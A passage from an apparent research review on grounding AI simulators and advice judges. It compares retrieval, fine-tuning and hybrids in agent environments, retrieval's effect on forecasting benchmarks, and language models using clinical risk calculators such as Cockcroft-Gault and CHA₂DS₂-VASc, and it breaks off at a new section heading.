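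Fine-tuning led to higher rewards than retrieval in 15 of the 20 combinations of four language models and five environments, though retrieval did better with all four models in Chameleon. Fine-tuning's overall advantage surprised Ashok and colleagues, because earlier studies of factual question answering had usually favoured retrieval. The results probably differ because a factual question often needs one missing fact, which a passage can supply, while predicting what an environment will do takes many small regularities that five retrieved examples may not cover.

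The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B, the largest of the four models. The agent would score 1 with a perfect simulator.

| | No simulator | Ungrounded simulator | Five random records | Five retrieved records | Fine-tuned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| TextWorld | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
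| Chameleon | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Sotopia | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In WebShop, the agent scored 0.90 when it followed its own first choice and 0.60 when it used an ungrounded simulator. Presumably the simulator invented product pages that led the agent to give up good choices. Retrieval raised the score to 0.92, but most of that gain only reversed the harm caused by the simulator, and the improvement over using no simulator was 0.02. A developer who compares a grounded judge only with an ungrounded one would miss this, so the comparison should also include a judge that rates the advice directly, without a predicted outcome.

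Weaker agents had less to lose. Mistral-7B earned nothing in WebShop by itself, 0.17 with the ungrounded simulator and 0.33 with retrieval.

The hybrid in the last column is a simulator that Ashok and colleagues fine-tuned to use retrieved records. Every training example came with similar steps from other episodes, but none from its own, because the next few steps could have revealed the answer. The hybrid was best in 17 of the 20 combinations. On average it reached 77% of the reward available with a perfect simulator, compared with 60% for the next-best method.

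Sotopia is the environment most like everyday advice, because the outcome depends on how someone else responds. But the negotiating partner is also a language model, which may be easier for another language model to predict than a person would be. Gemma-4-31B also had almost no room to improve in Sotopia.

### When the search finds the wrong record

If a grounded simulator makes a bad prediction, either the search missed the right material or the simulator misread it. Mei and colleagues could check the search against passages they had picked by hand. A store of past cases has no such labels, and it may contain no good match. Ashok and colleagues therefore define the right record by its effect on the prediction:

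1. Take a test case with a known result, and find the 20 stored records most similar to it.
2. Have the simulator predict the result 20 times, each time with a different one of these records in the prompt and everything else unchanged.
3. Compare each prediction with the real result. The record that led to the most accurate prediction counts as the right one.
4. Check whether the ordinary search had put that record in its top five.

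They call this a counterfactual intervention because it shows what the simulator would have predicted if the search had returned something else. Recall@5, the share of test cases that pass the last step, was below 0.7 in Chameleon and TextWorld, the two environments for which they report it. The true figure could be lower, since a better record might lie outside the 20.

This figure is hard to compare with the 85–90% in *R-WoM*, where the target was a passage that a person considered relevant. It also doesn't mean that 30% of the predictions were wrong, because the search may miss the best record and still return five that are nearly as good, and one record may rank best by luck. Five records drawn at random from the 20 would include the right one 25% of the time, so the search did better than chance.

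Changing only the search gives stronger evidence that these misses matter. The basic version joins the situation and the action into one text and searches for similar texts. A two-stage version first finds the 50 records with the most similar situations, then ranks those by how similar the action is. The two-stage version nearly doubled the agent's total reward in TextWorld, from 6.50 to 12.62, and was the best method in three of the four environments tested. Averaging two separate similarity scores was less dependable, since it was the best method in WebShop but cut the reward in TextWorld to 4.12.

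Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, reached the opposite conclusion about what to match. They search for records by action alone, because a long description of the situation can outweigh the few words that describe the action. In ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B predicted the exact next observation 2.7% of the time without records and 56.3% of the time with records found this way. With records found by an older method that searches by situation and action together, it was right 34.3% of the time.

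The two findings may be compatible. In a separate check with a smaller Gemma model, Zhang and colleagues erased the stored records before every new ALFWorld episode, and accuracy fell only from 52.9% to 43.9%. Most of the useful records therefore came from earlier in the same episode, where the situation already matched and only the action needed comparing. This suggests that a system giving advice should search a user's own history by action first (for example, the last time they tried a strict budget) and other people's records by situation first.

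More accurate predictions did not always lead to better decisions. The older retrieval method predicted outcomes in ALFWorld and a science game more accurately than a simulator with no records, yet agents using it completed fewer tasks than agents with no simulator in all eight combinations tested. Zhang and colleagues' system did better once it withheld predictions with a low average probability per token, and agents using it then outperformed agents with no simulator in six of the eight combinations. This filter would still let through mistakes to which the model assigned a high probability.

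This may be because an agent needs only a few details of a prediction to be right. *MemWM* points out that a prediction can share nearly all its words with the real result and still have the wrong price or product. Ashok and colleagues also found that in TextWorld and Sotopia, retrieval produced predictions closer to the real results than fine-tuning did, but agents performed worse with them. A judge comparing predictions about two mortgages would have the same problem if only the interest rate were wrong.

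### Choosing between manuals, cases and training

Manuals are the natural choice when an institution or a machine determines the outcome by written rules, such as whether a benefits claim will succeed, what a program does with a file, or how a lender treats a missed payment. They need no recorded outcomes, and a developer can replace one on the day the rules change. Searching them is also quick. In *R-WoM*, the search took about five seconds of a task that lasted between seven and 16 minutes. However, people may not follow the rules in practice. A tenancy handbook can explain when an eviction is lawful, but a landlord may start an unlawful one, or may choose not to evict when the law allows it.

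Past cases are more useful when the outcome depends on habits or reactions that nobody has written down. A small store of cases can be enough to start with. In TextWorld and Sotopia, retrieval came close to its best performance with about 40 recorded steps, while fine-tuning achieved almost nothing until it had about 80. The store should also include some unusual choices, because retrieval worked best when the agent that collected the records spent half its steps on deliberate exploration. Records of advice will rarely be so varied, because people choose their own actions. For example, if most people who leave a job to start a business have savings, their results will make the move look safer than it would be for someone without any.

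Further training makes sense when there are thousands of recorded outcomes and the environment is stable. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models of seven and eight billion parameters, which then predicted the next state in ALFWorld with more than 99% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, reached 77% with three examples in its prompt. About 20,000 recorded episodes were enough for ALFWorld, but results on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000, and results on a set of software tools were still improving at 160,000. A bank may have that many loan histories, but few organisations have even 70,000 records of what people did with career advice. A fine-tuned simulator's predictions are also harder to check because they can't be traced to a source passage, and the simulator must be retrained when the rules change. Where the records do exist,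 the results from Ashok and colleagues favour the hybrid.

Before simulating an outcome, a simulator should look up what it can about the current case. In *From Word to World*, plans that an agent made in a simulated WebShop worked in the real WebShop only 56% as often as plans made in the real one. When the simulation started from the store's real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%. In the tenant's case, the simulator should read the lease and check whether the landlord has already booked a repair.

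A store of past cases also goes out of date when a developer uses the judge for training, because the assistant starts to give advice that the records don't cover. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulator that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments from past ones. As training changed the proposals it had to judge, the simulator's accuracy in picking the better of two fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. In a version that regularly ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the real results to the store, accuracy was still 61% at the end. This method will often not work for advice, because the results arrive too late to add to the store in time.

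## How much retrieval improves forecasts of real events

Outside software and games, the best measurements of how much retrieval helps come from forecasting studies. In these studies, a model estimates the probability of an event, such as a central bank raising its interest rate in July, with or without searching the news first. Once the outcome is known, researchers compute the estimate's Brier score.

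### Why search seemed useless in 2024

The first large studies found no benefit from retrieval. Karger and colleagues, who built a public set of questions called ForecastBench, reported in 2024 that their best language-model forecaster did not search, and that adding search made it less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues also found no evidence that internet access helped.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, attribute this partly to weak search. In the earlier systems, the model wrote a few queries, received the results and answered. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, the model reads the results of one query before choosing the next, a method they call agentic search. They compared the two methods on ForecastBench, using two commercial search providers.

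| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Provider B, fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Provider B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Provider A, fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Provider A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Search improved the score by between 0.0013, which a study could easily miss, and 0.0090, or about 7%. Changing the search provider affected the score slightly more than making the search agentic. Alur and colleagues suspect that provider B's pages contained little relevant text, while provider A returned direct answers to narrow questions.

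The gain was larger on the 76 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. Agentic search lowered the Brier score on these questions by 27%, from 0.116 to 0.085.

Weak search is a more convincing explanation for the 2024 results than the second one Alur and colleagues offer, that the earlier systems often gave the model the market price. A price already reflects much of the news, so a search has less to add. In their own test, however, good search improved the score almost as much with the price (by 0.028, from 0.103 to 0.075) as without it (by 0.031).

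They also tested the system on markets that were still open in August 2025, so search could not reveal the outcomes. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. These markets closed within days, and models of that time knew little about the preceding year. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2024. The measured benefit of search in this paper therefore ranged from 0.009 to 0.26, depending on the questions.

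Search also helped settle disagreements between forecasts. The system makes ten separate forecasts for each question, and their plain average scored 0.1140. When a supervising model read all ten and wrote its own forecast, the score worsened to 0.1168. When the supervisor instead identified where the ten disagreed and ran new searches on those points, the score improved to 0.1125. A consequence judge could likewise predict an outcome several times and search only where the predictions differ.

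### Eight models with and without retrieval

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) is a larger comparison with newer models. It introduces FABENCH, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions about finance, politics, health, weather and five other domains, all to be forecast as of 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

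Each of eight models answered the questions in four settings:

- without tools
- with an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then
- with live web search, screened to remove later information
- with both the archive and the web

The models could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. Wang and colleagues report accuracy as a Brier Index, which runs in the opposite direction from the Brier score, so higher is better:

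Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A constant 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, so its index is 50. A perfect forecaster gets 100. GPT-6 Astra's index of 58.42 with both sources converts back to a Brier score of (1 − 58.42/100)² ≈ 0.173. Its index of 54.33 without tools converts to 0.209.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Web | Both | Gain with both | Pages read per question with both |
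|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.33 | 57.57 | 58.33 | 58.42 | 4.09 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.78 | 57.24 | 58.48 | 58.02 | 4.24 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.51 | 56.48 | 57.59 | 57.60 | 4.09 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.04 | 56.48 | 57.42 | 57.48 | 2.44 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.39 | 56.36 | 57.81 | 57.23 | 5.84 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.15 | 55.77 | 56.35 | 56.18 | 3.03 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.36 | 54.88 | 55.20 | 54.69 | 2.33 | 4.0 |
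| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.31 | 50.48 | 50.92 | 51.78 | 1.47 | 0.6 |

Retrieval helped every model in every setting. With both sources, the average gain was 3.4 points, equivalent to lowering a Brier score from about 0.22 to 0.19. The archive alone produced about four fifths of this gain and can't contain later news, so leaked outcomes explain little of the gain.

The forecasts were still far from certain. The correct answer was yes for 62% of the questions, and someone who knew that and always answered 62% would score about 51.5. The average model without tools scored only slightly better, at 53.0. The best model with retrieval had about 31% less squared error than a constant 50% forecast.

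Having both sources was no better than having the web alone. Wang and colleagues compared each model's three retrieval runs question by question. The run with both sources was the best in 32% of cases, in the middle in 36% and the worst in 32%. A third run with the same information would give the same result, so the models were not picking out the better source.

Fifty-four questions matched a contract on Polymarket, a prediction market, so Wang and colleagues could compare the models with the market price just before the forecast date. Without retrieval, every model scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below it and 2.7 points above. This is impressive, but half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket came from small markets, with no more than about $10,400 in lifetime trading. Alur and colleagues used only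 markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and there the market scored 0.111 and their system 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not.

The gain from retrieval also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 6.3 points for technology, 5.4 for culture and 0.6 for sports, while retrieval made results for geopolitics 0.7 points worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that technology and culture questions often ask whether an announced event will happen on schedule, which a company's own page can help answer. Coverage of geopolitics consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. These figures are rough because most domains had fewer than 35 questions. If the pattern holds, a judge should gain more from searching when an institution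 has published its plans than when the sources are mostly commentators' predictions.

An earlier set of questions showed little or no benefit from retrieval. On 232 questions posed as of 1 March 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without tools, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the web. Two smaller models changed by between −0.4 and +1.6 points. These runs used an older version of the search tools and allowed only 20 tool calls per question, whereas DeepSeek made 33 on average in the July test. The 3.4-point gain therefore depends on the set-up and the questions.

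### Searching once and searching thoroughly

Across the eight models, those that opened more pages tended to gain more from retrieval (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings). A model's accuracy without tools had little relation to its gain (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. A likely reason is that a search result shows at most 500 characters of a document, and the decisive fact may come later.

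But eight models is a small sample, and the models that read more may also be better at research in other ways. The runs with the archive alone suggest that reading is only part of the explanation. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra opened 0.4 pages per question and still gained 3.2 points. With both sources, it opened about ten times as many pages, but its gain was less than one point larger. News articles usually put the main facts first, so a short extract may often be enough.

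Experiments that vary the retrieval but keep the model the same are stronger evidence. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 42.0% of the time without retrieval, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers, and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Scores can fall below 50% because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. The researchers found that abstracts alone biased the model towards older ideas.

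In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) wrote 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, such as which team would win the Super Bowl. Models had to propose possible answers and give each a probability. One day before each event, GPT 5.5 either received the results of a single query, the question's title, or could search without limit. Its top answer was correct 31.2% of the time with unlimited search, twice as often as with the single query.

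The single query also left the model badly overconfident, as its Brier skill score shows. This score starts at 1 and subtracts the squared error of each probability, including the error on the true answer. If a model gives 70% to the wrong team and 20% to the winner, it gets

1 − (0.7 − 0)² − (0.2 − 1)² = 1 − 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.13.

Giving no forecast scores 0. A forecaster whose probabilities match how often its answers come true cannot average below 0, so a negative average means the forecaster puts too much probability on wrong answers. With the single query, GPT 5.5's average was highly negative. In another test, Goel and colleagues stopped adding news on the first day but let the model keep revising its forecasts for three months. It became more confident without new evidence, and its average also ended below 0.

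Thorough search did not fully correct the probabilities. Running a new search the day before each event gave more correct top answers than updating forecasts as news arrived (31.2% against 24.8%), but the skill score hardly changed. Weighing a 10% risk of eviction against a small saving in rent depends on the 10% being accurate, so a better top answer doesn't help a judge much with that decision. In FABENCH, however, retrieval brought stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies for seven of the eight models.

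Thorough research requires a model to process a lot of text. With both sources, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 968,000 input tokens per question, compared with 55,000 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### How models misjudge what they find

To find out when retrieval fails, Wang and colleagues averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each FABENCH question, with and without retrieval, and compared the averages with 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. Retrieval moved the average from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the set, the average was worse than 0.25 both with and without retrieval.

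This last figure is less bad than it sounds. A forecaster who says 75% every time and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, yet scores worse on a quarter of the questions than a 50% forecast would. To show actual mistakes, Wang and colleagues examined the recorded searches and reasoning for eight questions.

Retrieval improved the forecasts in one of these cases, which asked whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Models without tools gave this a probability of 60–83%, based on a long series of unchanged rates. With retrieval, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was rising, and every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less. The bank raised the rate.

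Another question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. With the archive, every model gave a probability of 40% or less. With web search, four models gave 50–75%, but no launch took place. Two of the four cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme that the launch would come at the end of 2026 or later. They seem to have done this because the unofficial report was more specific. A judge could make the same mistake if a forum post gives an exact date for a benefits payment and a newer official notice says only that payments will be late. Showing the date and issuer of every passage might prevent this.

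Sometimes the sources are wrong. Industry forecasts for the opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana* were well above $56.6 million, and the models gave a 72–99% probability that the film would pass that figure. Some models found more pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. A 90% forecast that it would pass $56.6 million has a Brier score of 0.81. Better search would not have helped, because the models reported the consensus correctly, but they could have been less certain, since forecasts that agree may all depend on the same assumptions.

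The models also applied correct evidence to the wrong case. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models retrieved evidence that a planned gold coin would take months to produce, applied that timeline to every Trump coin, and lowered their forecasts to 35% or less. But the Mint released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track, so retrieval made every model's forecast worse.

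Organising the evidence before forecasting can help. *ForeDreamer* (2026) uses one model to search and make the forecast, and a second to turn the search results into notes for that question. On a public set of forecasting questions, a small model, Qwen3.5-Flash, had a Brier score of 0.2059 when it read the full search results, 0.1876 with ordinary retrieval of selected passages and 0.1471 with the complete system. Part of the gain came from a list of lessons the system drew from earlier forecasts. Without updates to that list, the score was 0.1769, so the notes alone were only modestly better than ordinary retrieval. With another small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, the complete system improved on ordinary retrieval by only 0.016. Notes can't correct an error that all the sources share.

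### From events to actions

These forecasts are all about whether something will happen, while a judge of advice has to predict what one person's action will cause, and being good at one doesn't make someone good at the other. Suppose people who see a debt adviser default more often than other borrowers because they were in worse trouble to begin with. A forecaster who knows this will correctly give the adviser's clients a high chance of default. If the advice lowers that chance, a judge that relied on the forecast would mark down a useful recommendation.

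Goel and colleagues limited *FutureSim* to events that the model's own actions could not significantly change, because otherwise they would have had to simulate worlds that never existed. The evidence is also different for personal decisions, because news archives cover central banks and film openings but not how a particular landlord treats late rent.

Some studies ask models to predict the effect of an action. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical trials of drugs, and most of its questions ask whether patients given a treatment will do significantly better than a comparison group. Because the trials assign patients at random, the treatment is the likely cause of any significant difference. For each trial, the researchers retrieved about 15 similar completed trials with their results and told the model to consider how these differed from the new one.

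This helped only a little. On questions about whether the treatment would do better, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 71.9% in one set of trials and from 73.7% to 73.8% in another. These figures weight "yes" and "no" cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. On questions about whether a trial would meet its stated goal, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose 4.9 points in the second set, while GPT-5's fell 2.7 points. Older statistical methods, trained on features such as a trial's size and phase, remained competitive.

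When retrieval led a model to a wrong answer, the retrieved trials were usually relevant, but the model had overlooked an important difference between them and the trial it was predicting. For example, a small model based its prediction for a trial called MIRACLE on an earlier one called MARVEL, although MIRACLE enrolled the group of patients that MARVEL had excluded. The same error occurred with the Trump coin. This error is a serious risk for a judge of personal advice, because the user may differ from the people in any study the judge retrieves.

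Records are more useful when they come from the same setting as the prediction. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted how much an untried change would improve an AI system. Giving them results from earlier experiments in the same environment made their predictions more accurate in all five environments and raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains by 0.27 on average. But researchers can't run repeated controlled experiments on someone's career as they can on software.

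Training on past outcomes can improve forecasts more than retrieval does. In the study by Wen and colleagues, leading models did no better than chance on the full test, even with retrieval. GPT-4.1 with retrieval was right 77% of the time after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons.

Predictions of how people will respond are harder to test and have been less successful. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how activity on the fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network, would change after the system's rules changed. The models read the new policy and earlier activity data but did not search. They predicted the direction of change with only partial success. The correct answers came from comparing actual activity with a statistical projection of the old trend, and Fan and colleagues caution that something other than the new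 rules may have caused the difference.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) avoids this problem by using two randomised field trials, in Ghana and Sweden, that tested ways to change people's behaviour, ranging from information to cash payments. The researchers fine-tuned language models on related trials and surveys, plus a small pilot sample from the trial itself. The models did not reproduce the interventions' effects on behaviour, and they made the estimates no more precise than a simple regression on four items did. Retrieval might work better than fine-tuning, but a judge that searched for related trials would start from much the same evidence.

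## Using clinical calculators

For many medical outcomes, researchers have already followed large groups of patients and condensed the results into a short rule, so a simulator doesn't have to estimate the probability from articles and past cases. A *clinical calculator* applies such a rule to one person. Doctors use calculators to estimate the risk of a stroke, judge how well the kidneys are working or choose a dose, and the website MDCalc offers hundreds of them.

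Some calculators add up points. The HEART score, for people with chest pain, gives points for age, medical history, risk factors, a heart tracing and a blood test. Others are equations. The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, each minute. For a man, it is

(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

A language model that uses a calculator has to get four steps right:

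1. **Choose the score.** Several calculators may cover the same organ or disease, and some exist in more than one version.
2. **Extract the inputs.** Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, describes notes on a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The task called for the emergency value, which gives a clearance of 30. A model used the earlier one, which gives 61.
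3. **Convert the units.** Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where 2.0 mg/dL is about 177. Entering 177 unconverted gives a clearance of 0.3.
4. **Interpret the result.** A clearance of 30 has to become a prediction about this man, for example that the usual dose of a drug could build up in his blood.

The calculator itself does only the arithmetic between the third and fourth steps.

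### Remembering the formula or looking it up

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most later work uses. Each of its 1,047 questions contains a patient note and a request for a particular value, and together they cover 55 calculators from MDCalc. Answers had to match the reference exactly for point scores and come within 5% of it for most equations. GPT-4, the best model, was right 20.8% of the time when it answered at once and 37.9% when it reasoned step by step. With one solved example for the same calculator, it reached 50.9%. The example showed how to apply the rule, so the models' main weakness seemed to be a lack of knowledge of the rules.

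In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe audited the benchmark's code for all 55 calculators and found more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelled variable name, an index of chronic illness never added the points for liver disease. The conversion factor for fentanyl patches was 0.13 instead of 2.4, which would understate the opioid dose about 18-fold. Several errors had reached the reference answers, so the benchmark could mark a correct answer wrong. A judge that calls a calculator is also exposed to mistakes in the calculator's code.

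In the audit, Krohn-Grimberghe also questioned what the test measures. Doctors look formulas up, so he argues that a model should have them too. He added each calculator's specification to the prompt, including the formula, inputs and expected units. The table compares these "open-book" results with earlier ones.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best direct prompting on the HELM leaderboard | 34.8% |
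| Specialised approaches (extra training, tools or long reasoning with code) | 61–74% |
| GLM-4.6V, no formula | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V, formula supplied | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7, no formula (275 questions) | 36.0% |
| GLM-4.7, formula supplied (275 questions) | 85.5% |

Two mid-range models given the formula did better than every specialised system in the comparison. Detailed instructions on how to read the notes raised GLM-4.6V's score by only half a point and lowered GLM-4.7's by a point and a half. However, the rows come from different versions of the benchmark. Both GLM models could also run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so even without the formula. The specifications came from the benchmark's own code, so they also showed which version of a formula the benchmark used.

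GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. If it also solved everything GLM-4.6V had solved, it would score 94.7%. Counting faulty and ambiguous questions as correct would raise the score to 97.4%. Therefore, most of the remaining difficulty for a strong model with the right formula is in reading the notes, at least when the question specifies the calculation.

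### Letting a program do the calculation

A model given a formula in the prompt still has to apply it. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues instead let models call programs written for specific calculations. According to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, this cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA. Both kinds of agent did better with these programs than with retrieved text or a general code interpreter alone.

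*RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu et al., 2025) connects a small model to 387 risk calculators from MDCalc. The model first picks a calculator from a shortlist (as "Decider"), then fills in the inputs and runs it (as "Executor"), and finally checks the record and can send the work back (as "Reviewer"). RiskAgent answered 76–78% of 12,352 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 56–59% for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model without the calculators. It picked the right calculator in 93–98% of cases but got the inputs right in only 68–71%.

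Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose inputs for each calculator, entered them into MDCalc and used the output as the correct answer. These questions therefore measure how well a model operates MDCalc, not whether the predictions came true. A model would score just as well if a calculator's risk estimates were outdated.

In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models create clinical calculators as well as use them. The models screened about 340,000 abstracts of medical papers and wrote 24,190 calculators as Python programs, then kept 2,164 after checking them. In a manual review of 100, about 88% had correct logic. The programs agreed with manual calculation 91.6% of the time on ordinary test cases and 84% on harder ones, where patients were close to a cut-off. GPT-4 answered 87.7% of 350 exam-style questions correctly with these tools, against 40.9% without them. But Jin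 and colleagues built the questions from the calculators, which favours the tools. According to the 2024 version of *AgentMD*, GPT-4 chose the wrong calculator for 62 of these questions and still answered 26 of them correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the right calculator.

Real notes were harder for the system. Jin and colleagues ran 16 common calculators on 698 notes from an emergency department, and doctors reviewed the five patients with the highest predicted risk for each calculator. When the calculator was at least partly suitable for the patient, the doctors rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. The HEART score did badly because the system made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes.

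The design in the 2024 version handles missing values better by calculating the result for the best and worst possible values and reporting the range. A judge should do this too, because it usually reads a finished conversation and can't ask the user anything. A wide range also shows that the assistant should have asked the user for the missing values.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error more clearly. For each calculator, GPT-5.5 looks up the rule once, writes a program and corrects it using eight solved examples. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each patient's notes and fills in a fixed form for the program. On a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, this system was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% when Qwen3-8B gave the answer directly. Qwen3-8B had extra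 training in both cases.

Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from extraction and 66 from the programs or their output. In one extraction error, the notes said that a man took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but did not mention high cholesterol. The small model recorded that he didn't have it, and his HEART score came out as 4 instead of 5. The small model filled in 97.5% of fields correctly, but an error in any important field can make the score wrong. If a score had ten inputs and errors occurred independently at that rate, about 22% of patients would have at least one wrong input.

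One faulty program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program converted hydrocortisone at the wrong rate and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. It will make the same mistake for every patient on that drug. A consistent error like this can be worse for training than random noise because the assistant can learn it.

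Accuracy depends heavily on how the program is written. Given the correct inputs, programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory produced the right answer in 74.5% of cases. Looking up the rule and repairing the program raised this to 94.9%, although some of the gain probably came from learning the benchmark's conventions for rounding and dates. A developer of a judge would do better to use an existing, maintained calculator where there is one. The pipeline may matter less with a stronger model. Zhong and colleagues cite a result of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an ordinary Python interpreter.

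### When nobody names the calculator

People who ask an assistant for medical advice rarely mention a clinical score. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving models questions about a clinical goal, such as assessing the risks of stroke and bleeding before treatment. The models had to work out which of 77 calculators to use, and often needed several.

Their best system produced the right score 80.2% of the time when the question named the calculator and 59.5% when it gave only a goal. With a named calculator, most errors were wrong input values or wrong categories, and about 8% were mistakes in unit conversion. With only a goal, almost 80% of the errors came from missing a calculator, choosing the wrong one or choosing too many. Accuracy on these goal-only questions fell from 59.5% to 46.1% without the search that narrowed the 77 calculators to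 a shortlist, and to 53.4% without the checks on inputs and their units.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 118 tasks with vague requests, in which they had to find the patient's details in a hospital database with nine tables. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, chose 66.7% of the required calculators and found 71.1% of the required inputs, but only 33.9% of its results were correct on average. The models could search the web for the calculators' rules and run Python, but most did little of either. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.08 web searches per task, and GPT-5 ran Python 0.06 times per task. Training a four-billion-parameter model to look up every rule and run every calculation raised its share of correct results from 3.1% to 15.0%.

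These models are now about a year old, and newer ones use tools more readily. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing the calculators for each topic in advance. For example, the judge could always calculate the same two scores for advice about an irregular heartbeat.

### A missed line in the notes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. If a clot travels to the brain, it causes an ischaemic stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that make clots less likely, reduce this risk but cause bleeding. Doctors estimate the stroke risk with a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which gives:

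- one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, an age of 65 to 74, and female sex
- two points each for an age of 75 or over, and for an earlier stroke, transient ischaemic attack (TIA, or "mini-stroke") or similar clot

A 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes scores 4 on the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke-risk score. If her notes also mention "slurred speech in 2019, gone within the hour; TIA clinic agreed", the TIA adds two points and her score should be 6. A model that overlooks this line will still calculate 4.

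The judge needs rates from real patients to turn points into a risk. Friberg, Rosenqvist and Lip (2012) calculated these rates for about 90,000 people in Sweden who had atrial fibrillation and took no anticoagulant. The rate of ischaemic stroke was 4.8% a year at a score of 4 and 9.7% at a score of 6, so missing the line halves the predicted risk.

This mistake would barely change the Brier score. If the true risk is 9.7%, a forecast of 4.8% increases the expected score by (0.097 − 0.048)² = 0.0024, from about 0.088 to 0.090. To find such errors, developers should compare the extracted inputs with the notes instead of waiting for outcomes.

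In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a new version of the score, CHA₂DS₂-VA, which leaves out the point for female sex. The woman scores 3 on it without the TIA and 5 with it. Her risk has not changed, but a judge that looks up the new score in the old Swedish table would read 3.2% instead of 4.8% without the TIA, and 7.2% instead of 9.7% with it. The judge should therefore store the score with its table of rates, version and date.

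### When a correct score gives the wrong risk

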